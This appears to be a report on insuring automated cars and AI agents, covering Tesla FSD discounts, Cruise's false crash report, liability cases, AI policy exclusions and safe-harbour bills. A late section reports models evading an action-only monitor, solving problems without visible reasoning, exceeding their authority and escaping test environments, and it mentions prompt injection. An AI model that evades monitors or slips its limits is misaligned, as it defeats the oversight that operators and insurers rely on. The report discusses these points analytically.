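The figures also measure the software and its human supervisor together. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, the hardest miles count as manual ones and FSD looks safer than it is. Tesla's own insurance business offers a smaller discount than Lemonade. Carscoops reports that it gives at most 10% off to customers who use FSD for more than half their driving. At Lemonade's rate, a customer who used it for 60% of their miles would save about 30%.

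Outsiders cannot easily check Tesla's numbers. In June, two US senators asked the federal traffic safety regulator to examine them, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). The Netherlands has approved FSD and wants the rest of the EU to adopt it, but Claims Journal's *Pressured By Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (2026) reports that regulators have not released the safety data.

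Lemonade can check the figures against its own claims. On its second-quarter investor call, Lemonade (2026) reported that its car insurance business had grown 60% in a year and that it had launched the policy in Colorado and Indiana. Claims across all its products came to about 60% of premiums, but that includes home insurance and manual driving, so it does not show whether FSD miles were profitable. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) put the discount at about 50% in October, so Lemonade was still offering it after nine months of claims. This is weak evidence of safety, because a growing insurer may keep an unprofitable discount to attract customers.

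The discount is also small next to the price of the software. Someone who pays 10 cents a mile for insurance and drives 12,000 miles a year, half of them with FSD, would save $300 a year. An FSD subscription costs $99 a month, according to InsideEVs, or $1,188 a year. Cheaper insurance can help Tesla sell subscriptions, but most buyers will need another reason to subscribe.

Robotaxi companies buy insurance for whole fleets. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes an agreement for Allianz Partners to work with Waymo on fleet insurance, product liability cover and safety research, starting in Germany. In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, and PYMNTS reports minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. With that much cover, a robotaxi company could probably pay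 the damages from an ordinary crash.

### What Cruise left out

Insurers and regulators can rely on crash records only if companies report honestly. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Local News Matters (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

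Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Its report left out the second movement and the dragging, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* explains. Without those details, the accident looked mostly like the fault of the driver who had fled. The dragging showed a failure in Cruise's own software.

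California withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software and later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case, and officials cited the company's prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

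The two federal payments came to $2 million, which is very little for a company that had spent billions on robotaxis. Losing the permit did far more damage. It is hard to say how much of that damage honest reporting would have prevented, since California also considered Cruise's cars a danger to the public. But a company that needs a regulator's permission to operate has much more to lose from a false report than the fine.

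Even accurate crash reports do not show how safe a company's cars are unless the company also reports its mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies do not. A company with a good record can therefore gain from publishing its mileage, while one with a bad record can legally hide its crash rate.

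### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

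The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video that the car recorded just before the crash, and they hired an expert who recovered them. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the evidence was there. It also accused the plaintiffs of inventing a story to blame the car when the driver had accepted responsibility.

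In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla appealed. Business and insurance groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* that the court should reverse the judgment. Three state attorneys general agree, but if the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)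 lists the appeal as pending.

Besides the dispute over the data, the jury heard about the design of Autopilot and how Tesla had described it to drivers, so the verdict does not show how much the dispute added to the punitive damages. But the case shows that a company takes a large risk when it tells a court that data does not exist, because an expert may find the data in the car.

A company could avoid this problem by recording less, much as a chemical manufacturer can avoid bad results by not testing. This would be harder for a car company, because its software needs sensor data to drive, its engineers need crash data to improve the software, and an insurer like Lemonade needs to know when the software was driving.

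### Geistfeld's proposal

In 2017, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed that courts use the record of a whole fleet to decide whether a self-driving car is reasonably safe, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash. When a person causes a crash, a court asks how that person drove, but all the cars running the same software have, in effect, the same driver. Under his proposal, a manufacturer meets its duty to design the software reasonably safely if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars.

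The manufacturer would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk of a crash. Geistfeld proposes that insurers use the fleet data to calculate an annual premium, which the manufacturer would disclose. If insurance cost $1,200 a year for a conventional car and $600 for the automated one, buyers could compare the risks without reading a safety report.

He also proposes that NHTSA turn both requirements into federal regulations. A manufacturer that followed them would satisfy its corresponding duties under tort law in most states, and the regulations would override claims based on those duties in the rest. The manufacturer would remain liable for broken hardware, programming errors and, with some qualification, hacking. It could also be liable if it designed the car to protect passengers at the expense of people outside.

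Under this proposal, good evidence would save the manufacturer money by lowering its premium and protecting it in court. But a pedestrian hit by a car whose software worked as designed could not recover damages from a manufacturer that had met both duties, however badly the car drove on that occasion. The parties would also argue about what counts as working as designed. For example, Cruise's software did not detect a woman under the car, and a court could treat that as a programming error or as a limit of a design that was safe on average.

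A manufacturer would need a lot of driving to pass the test. If a fleet has no crashes of a certain kind in *n* miles, its true rate of such crashes is below 3/*n* per mile with about 95% confidence. Based on Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, a fleet would need about 29 million miles without a serious injury to show that its serious-injury rate was less than half the human rate. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the same proof for deaths would take about 500 million miles without one. Very few companies could drive that far before selling their first car, and it is nearly twice what Waymo has driven.

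The result also depends on which crashes count. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco easily passes Geistfeld's test, but the 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes that IIHS found there does not.

### What carries over to AI agents

Insurers can price automated driving because crashes are frequent, most are minor, and companies must report them. Insurers can also compare the number of crashes per mile with that of human drivers.

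AI agents that do office work share some of these features. A purchasing agent makes frequent, mostly cheap mistakes that its operator can count, such as ordering forty chairs instead of four. A log can separate the agent's orders from those an employee placed, as Tesla's data separates automated miles from manual ones. An insurer could then charge per thousand orders and change the price when the developer updates the model.

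But there is no good human baseline, because hardly any company records how often its employees buy the wrong thing. The amount at stake also varies more between orders than between miles. An agent that buys printer paper and one that moves company funds might each complete 1,000 tasks, so an insurer might do better to count the dollars each agent handles.

Reporting is also weaker for AI agents. The White House has ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents, but an operator does not generally have to report every mistaken purchase or the number of tasks its agents complete. Without the number of tasks, an insurer cannot calculate how often incidents happen, which was also the problem with Cruise's list of crashes. Laboratory tests can fill only part of the gap. OpenAI's tests for unauthorised transactions, for example, were deliberately difficult, so an insurer could not use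 the results to price cover for ordinary office work.

Claims experience is almost no help in pricing the risk of rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a catastrophe less than once in 10 billion tasks, a developer would need about 30 billion tasks without a catastrophe. The developer would probably replace the model long before then, and the old model's record might be little help in estimating the new one's risk.

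Small failures are an unreliable guide to large ones. Even for Waymo, injury crashes fell by 82% and serious ones by 95%, so an insurer that estimated the second reduction from the first would have overestimated the danger. With AI agents, an insurer could underestimate it, because a simple check on large orders would improve an agent's claims record without reducing the larger dangers. An insurer can use a log to price the risk of wrong orders, but it would have to price the risk of a catastrophe mostly by judgment, as nuclear insurers do.

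## Insurance for AI companies: exclusions, test-based cover and price

Some insurers would rather not make that judgment and have started to exclude AI-related losses from their ordinary policies. Most businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or defame a competitor. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses as they would for any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

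### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Insurers have dealt with silent cover before. About 20 years ago they realised that standard policies were paying for losses from hacking and data breaches that nobody had considered when setting the price. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of this wording.

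| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

The definition applies to any machine learning system that can create text, images, code or other content, which includes nearly every chatbot and AI agent. The phrase "arising out of" may cause more disputes. If a hotel's AI purchasing agent orders the wrong cleaning fluid and a guest is burned after a cleaner uses it, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the hotel could blame the cleaner. Courts tend to favour the customer when an insurance contract is ambiguous, as Trout notes, but the hotel might have to sue to find out whether it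 is covered.

Insurers have been asking state regulators to approve the new wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that these requests are increasing and that she expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon. An insurer that gets approval would not have to use the exclusion, so the requests do not show how many policies now contain one.

When an insurer excludes AI risks, a company gets no insurance benefit from good evidence that its AI can be controlled. A company that has tested its agent for a year loses the same cover as a competitor that never tested. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies however well a customer manages its AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers instead make good risk management a condition of full cover.

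Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They sorted the threats into four groups: those that some policy explicitly covers, those that older policies don't mention and so may cover, those that insurers now exclude, and those that fall outside conventional private insurance.

Silent cover depends partly on how the law classifies AI, which is disputed. According to a summary of a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, product liability insurance may pay when AI causes physical harm, particularly where the law treats software as a product, but it does not pay for discrimination or purely financial loss. The report concludes that many businesses using AI have no cover for financial loss, defamation or data leaks caused by the AI's output.

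Trout was more optimistic in 2025, when insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most kinds of AI harm seen by then. But he wrote before the new standard exclusions came into use, and he was sure that existing policies would not pay for a catastrophe. Nearly all of them exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any single error, however many people sue.

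### Policies that depend on tests

A few insurers now explicitly cover AI. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* describes this market as early and thin, and Munich Re's standalone AI policy as the most developed. The insurer CFC has announced explicit AI wording in seven of its main kinds of policy. Demand is still low because large AI losses have been rare.

Munich Re's policy pays when an AI system falls short of an agreed performance standard. Suppose a software company promises hospitals that its billing agent will miscode no more than 2% of invoices, and an insurer agrees to pay up to $5 million if it does worse. The insurer runs the agent on 2,000 old invoices, and it miscodes 20 of them, or 1%. With 95% confidence, the true error rate on invoices like these is between about 0.6% and 1.5%, so the promise looks safe. If the insurer had tested only 200 invoices and found two errors,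 the range would have extended to about 3.6%, which is above the promised 2%.

The insurer can use the test results to set the price. If it thinks the agent has a 2% chance of breaking the promise, the expected loss is $100,000. If the smaller test leaves its estimate at 10%, the expected loss is $500,000. The test is useful because it measures almost exactly what the policy insures, but its results could become less reliable if the hospitals start sending harder invoices or the software company switches to a new model.

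Harm that an agent does to other people is harder to insure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, wrote the AIUC-1 standard for companies that sell AI agents. Trout writes in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that AIUC is developing the standards, audits and risk models insurers need to price AI, and that it helps customers turn better security into sales. A certificate could therefore be worth more to an agent's seller than the discount on its premium, for example if it won one extra contract worth $500,000 a year.

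Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes a similar approach. Armilla sets its terms and prices using outside evaluations and certificates, including evidence that a customer follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Following a management standard is weaker evidence than the invoice test, because a customer can have excellent procedures and still sell an agent that makes expensive mistakes.

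AIUC and Armilla both have a commercial interest in persuading customers that their assessments predict losses. The best evidence would come from comparing claims from certified and uncertified customers with similar agents, but the market is young and there has been little time to collect that data.

### What frontier developers can buy

The companies that train the most capable models need far more cover than a firm selling a billing agent. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, October 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not offer comprehensive cover. OpenAI had arranged some insurance for emerging AI risks through Aon. Semafor reported that the amount was disputed but could be as much as $300 million.

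That is less than the $500 million of private insurance required at each large US nuclear site, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit.

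Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October so that it could sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns in the filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

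Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, but the limits of the insurance market make this warning plausible. Trout found that the largest liability and property policies pay a few billion dollars, and that even a company with several of them probably has no more than $20 billion of cover. That would pay for a tenth of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

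### What uncertainty adds to the price

Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros studied the ambiguity loading in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), drawing on surveys in which they asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers to price hypothetical risks. All three groups wanted higher premiums when the probability of loss was ambiguous.

Trout thinks this caution may protect insurers from the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk wins the customer by charging the least. Suppose three insurers put the annual risk of a loss at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the true figure is 1%. The customer will buy from the first, which then collects half of what it needs to cover expected losses. An insurer that adds a margin whenever estimates differ widely is less likely to charge too little.

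Uncertainty about the risk can add a lot to the price of cover. Suppose an AI company wants $100 million of cover, and the insurer thinks the annual chance of losing the full amount is between 0.2% and 5%. If the insurer prices at the top of the range, it charges $5 million a year. If good evidence narrows the range to between 0.5% and 1.5%, it charges $1.5 million. The evidence is worth up to $3.5 million a year to the company.

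The company may not get the whole saving. If only its present insurer has seen the evidence, that insurer can lower the premium to $4 million and keep the rest of the saving. A company that can take its test results to another insurer is in a better position to bargain.

Pricing at the top of the range also makes a bad result less costly than it would be in court. The company already pays the premium for the highest risk in the range, so a test that put the risk between 4% and 5% would leave the premium at $5 million. If the company expects a 70% chance of the good result and a 30% chance of this bad one, testing saves it an average of $2.45 million a year. Unlike the chemical manufacturers that Wagner studied, which could save money by staying ignorant, this AI company pays more on average if it doesn't test.

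A company still has reasons to avoid the test. The result might put the risk above 5%, the insurer might refuse to renew the policy, and an injured person's lawyers might obtain the report. Even so, not knowing the risk is much less attractive when an insurer charges the company for it every year than when the company pays only after losing a lawsuit.

Trout's rates suggest how much insurers might charge to cover AI catastrophes. The last row comes from his conversations with insurers about a possible legal requirement for frontier developers to buy cover. The dollar figures are his rates applied to $100 million of cover.

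| Type of insurance | Typical annual premium, as a share of the maximum payout | Premium for $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions, for faulty products or services | 0.3% to 3% | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophes caused by frontier AI | 6% to 10% | $6 million to $10 million |

Leaving aside the insurer's costs, a rate of 6% to 10% would be fair if the developer had a catastrophe every 10 to 17 years. Some insurers may expect catastrophes that often, but much of the price is probably a charge for ambiguity about the risk and for the capital they would have to set aside.

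Even a large saving may matter little to a frontier developer. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, so the $3.5 million saving is less than an hour's revenue. On $2 billion of cover, the same reduction would save $70 million a year, less than a day's revenue. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, and a lower premium would not make up for even a week's delay. But $3.5 million could decide whether a start-up with revenue of $20 million a year makes a profit.

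An insurer has more influence over a large developer when it can refuse cover altogether. Trout observes that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance before large businesses will buy from them. A developer that lost this insurance could therefore lose customers, which would cost it far more than a high premium.

### Can alignment tests narrow the range?

Alignment tests usually measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. An insurer needs to know how often that misbehaviour will lead to an expensive claim, which depends on several other things.

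Suppose a company's agent makes 1 million decisions a year, and one in 1,000 gives it an opportunity to exceed its authority. It does so in 4% of those cases, and one in 100 of these failures causes a serious loss. The insurer should expect an average of 0.4 serious losses a year. But if each of those three rates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true average could be as low as 0.015 or as high as 10.8.

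A perfect alignment test would remove the uncertainty about only the 4% figure. The number of serious losses could then be from 0.04 to 3.6. That would cut the top of the range by two-thirds, which could be very valuable to the customer, but the insurer would still be uncertain by a factor of 81. It could learn more about the other two figures from records of how businesses use their agents and what happens when the agents fail. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore includes collecting incident data in its eight-part plan for AI insurance.

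An insurer could also monitor the agent after the policy starts, much as Lemonade receives data from Tesla's cars. This works only if the monitor detects serious misbehaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than older ones did.

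A clean record is less reassuring when the monitor may be missing incidents. If a monitor catches 90% of serious incidents and reports nine, there were probably about ten. If it catches only 30%, the same nine reports suggest about 30. An insurer that does not know which rate applies to the newest model has to allow for the higher number, so it may charge the company more even though the reports are the same.

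Frequent new models add to the cost of testing. The insurer could require a new test after each update, but then the customer would have to pay for several rounds of testing to earn one year's discount.

For some agents, limits on what they can do would be better evidence than tests of how they behave. If a payment system rejects any order above $200 and accepts no more than 500 orders a day, and an employee reviews the orders every evening, the agent can waste at most $100,000 before somebody notices. An insurer's engineer could check those limits in an afternoon. The limits would hold even if the model behaved differently in use than in tests, provided it could not change the payment system.

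A frontier developer cannot offer such a simple guarantee. Its customers use the same model for thousands of purposes, and a very capable model may get around the limits. The break-in at Hugging Face began when a model left a closed testing environment, so an insurer would want evidence of how strong the limits are, as well as evidence that they exist.

### Shared models and adverse selection

Insurance is cheapest when customers' accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer sells a $1 million policy to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% annual chance of a total loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that it pays more than $21 million in a given year is less than 1 in 1,000.

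Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and their 1% risk comes entirely from a fault that would affect them all at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $1 billion. It would have to keep about $990 million in reserve beyond the expected loss. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the businesses would pay almost $50 million more in premiums.

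GovAI warns of such correlated losses because many AI agents depend on models from a few companies. In a smaller example from Lyons, a badly calibrated vision system passes an entire run of defective products, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

A customer's own test results do little to solve this problem. Even if each of the 1,000 businesses proved that its risk was exactly 1%, the insurer could still face a $1 billion bill. It would gain more from evidence that a fault in the shared model would not spread, for example because half the businesses used a different model or could switch their agents off within minutes.

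Investors could carry some of the extreme risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* mentions as one proposal. Buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could increase the cover available, but they would not by themselves give anyone the job of inspecting a developer.

Adverse selection arises when customers know more about their risk than the insurer does, and the riskiest are the most eager to buy. Suppose half the companies that want $100 million of cover have a 0.5% annual risk of claiming the full amount, and half have a 3% risk. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge an average of $1.75 million a year to cover its expected losses. The safer companies expect to lose only $500,000 a year, so some may decide not to buy. If they all leave, the insurer must charge the remaining companies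 $3 million each.

Credible tests would let the safer companies prove that they are safer and pay a premium of $500,000 plus the insurer's costs. The insurer could then assume that any company refusing to be tested belongs to the riskier group. Safe companies would therefore have a strong reason to produce evidence, and refusing a test would no longer conceal a dangerous company's risk.

Cautious AI developers may buy more insurance than reckless ones. Trout cites research in which people who bought more insurance against natural disasters also took more precautions, apparently because they worried more. He expects overconfident AI founders to buy too little. The insurer's customers would then be safer than average, which would be good for the insurer but would leave the most dangerous developers uninsured.

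### When insurers make their customers safer

An insured company has less reason to be careful because its insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions improve safety by more than moral hazard worsens it.

He expects this to happen most often with catastrophes that injure outsiders. When a product often harms the people who buy it, they complain or go elsewhere, so its maker already has a reason to improve it. Customers give a company little warning of a rare disaster that hurts outsiders. Evidence from pollution insurance fits this view. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for severe accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made those accidents less common.

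Insurers told Trout that they give policies above about $100 million far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones, and mutuals have the best record. Competition can weaken an insurer's reason to invest in safety, because a rival can copy its research and offer the same customer a lower price.

His conditions are also relevant to the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan. A liability insurer can reduce its costs by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame for them. Under negligence, a single insurer that covered every frontier developer would want each of them to meet the industry's usual standard. But it might not want to pay for research that raised the standard, because courts could then find more of its customers careless. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents even when its customers met the standard, so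 it has more reason to look for better precautions.

Today's AI insurance meets few of these conditions. Most of it covers ordinary errors, excludes catastrophes and comes from competing general insurers. Trout thinks a badly designed legal requirement could make little difference. If the law required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of broad cover and allowed the usual exclusions, insurers would mostly wait for claims before studying the risk. The largest developers would probably buy from their own captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they cover.

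Under the catastrophe-only requirement he prefers, each frontier developer would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover above about $500 million, so the government would threaten to make the insurance industry create a pool if the developers did not form a mutual insurer. A $2 billion policy would pay only 1% of a $200 billion catastrophe, so most of the benefit to the public would have to come from the insurer's efforts to prevent one.

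*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policy interventions to develop a strong US market in which insurance speeds up the adoption of AI instead of slowing it down. Businesses may well adopt AI faster if insurers cover the losses from its mistakes, even if it makes no fewer of them. A policy could therefore speed up adoption, as Allen wants, without meeting Trout's standard.

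GovAI argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if the industry coordinated on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. Its precedents include Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. In both cases, people could study the same kinds of failure for years. That will be harder with AI models, because developers replace them every few months.

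### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. As Trout recounts their argument, cyber insurers have struggled to measure a company's security, so they base premiums largely on things they can check easily, such as its size and industry. They also help customers hire lawyers after a breach, and those lawyers sometimes suppress damaging findings. This can reduce the customer's liability while increasing the danger to everyone else.

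If AI insurers work the same way, they will charge a hospital and a toy shop different prices to cover the same agent, but charge careful and careless hospitals the same, so evidence of alignment would not lower the price. Trout replies that even crude prices would make developers pay something towards future catastrophes, and so discourage them from releasing risky models as widely. In a post for LawAI, he agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers will improve AI safety only if many other things go right.

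Cyber insurance has been profitable. Its loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, was 32.4% in 2017, below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. That was the year of NotPetya, a cyberattack that caused $3 billion of insured losses. Trout takes the low ratio as evidence that insurers had priced major attacks well. But the drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. The ratio for cyber insurance misses a large part of the damage, which fell on insurers whose other policies covered cyberattacks only because they didn't exclude them.

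Cyber insurance claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices. Trout attributes the losses to the pandemic, which sent employees home with poorly protected computers. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well, but cyber insurers had not considered how one might affect them. He concludes that insurers can often price a danger they have noticed, even with poor data, but fail badly when they have overlooked it. Evidence that reveals a new kind of AI failure could therefore be useful to an insurer before anyone can estimate how likely that failure is.

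However, the insurer may use that evidence to exclude the danger from cover. In the 1990s insurers noticed that many computers might fail at the start of 2000. They excluded the resulting losses but also pressed their customers to fix the software. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism cover became so scarce that the US government stepped in.

Profits alone cannot show whether cyber insurers made anyone safer. An insurer that expects $60 million in claims can halve that by preventing half the attacks or by capping its payments, and its profits will look much the same either way. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low payout limits for catastrophes explain part of the industry's success, and that good pricing across the whole market is little evidence that insurers can tell a secure company from an insecure one.

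Even so, insurers have made some customers more careful. Many now refuse cyber cover unless a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity to log in, such as a code sent to a phone. They can insist on this without calculating how much it lowers each customer's risk. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. An insurer would need evidence that the protection works on current agents, which is much easier to obtain than an estimate of the annual probability of a catastrophe.

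## Laws that offer liability protection in return for safety evidence

An insurer can reward evidence of control with a lower premium or better terms, but a legislature can offer more by changing what injured people can claim. Three bills from 2025 and 2026 would have given AI developers a safe harbour in return for evidence about the safety of their models. Only the California bill became law, after legislators had removed the protection.

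| Bill | Evidence required | Who checks it | Protection | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal RISE Act | Published documents on the model's tests, limits and instructions | Nobody in advance | Immunity when professionals use the model to serve clients | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or a harmful failure to update the documents |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published safety protocol and summary of test results | Nobody in advance | Immunity for the gravest harms | Intent, recklessness or breaking the protocol before release |
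| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Certificate for the model or application | A private body chosen by the state attorney general | Immunity for injuries and property damage | Intentional misconduct, or losing the certificate before the injury |
| California SB 813, as signed | Optional audit | A private auditor | None, though a court can consider the audit | Not applicable |

### Documents in return for immunity

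Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), covers AI that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work for clients. To gain immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests, performance and limits. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the guidance it gives to people who rate the model's answers during training. Professionals would receive a separate account of known failures and suitable uses.

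No official or auditor would check these documents. A court would examine them only after somebody sued and the developer claimed immunity. The model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so the standard would rise if competitors tested more and stay low if they all tested little.

A developer that discovered a new and material kind of failure would have 30 days to update its documents. Suppose doctors use a model to help with prescriptions, and on 1 March the developer finds that it sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. If a patient receives the wrong drug on 20 March, the developer keeps its immunity. If she receives it on 10 May instead, and the developer still hasn't updated the documents, she can sue. She must then prove that the missing warning caused her injury, which will be hard if her doctor never read the documents.

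The 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that stops looking for failures has less to report. The bill also protects developers where a negligence claim would otherwise be strongest, because its definition of an "error" includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's office argued that predictable standards would encourage safer AI and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. A patient could therefore still sue a careless doctor. But if the doctor checked an AI model's answer with reasonable care and still missed an error, the patient might have no claim against either the doctor or the model's developer.

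The bill has attracted little support. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) places it in the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Immunity for the largest disasters

Illinois SB 3444 would have protected developers from claims over much larger harms. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. These thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life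 Institute's model bill, which would make developers strictly liable for such disasters.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

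Weil called the immunity in SB 3444 "pretty indefensible", because a developer would get near-total protection from claims over extreme events in return for very little. Lior objected that victims would struggle to prove intent, and that the law does not usually require such proof from people harmed by highly dangerous activities. Recklessness would be somewhat easier to prove, but the best evidence would often be the developer's own tests, which could show that it knew of the danger. A developer that published a short summary and then tested no further would leave victims with less evidence.

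The threshold could also make a larger disaster cheaper for the developer than a smaller one. Suppose an agent breaks into factory control systems on its own and wrecks $900 million of machinery because its developer was careless. Under the ordinary rules, the developer could owe the full amount. If the damage were $1.1 billion instead, a developer that qualifies for immunity would owe nothing.

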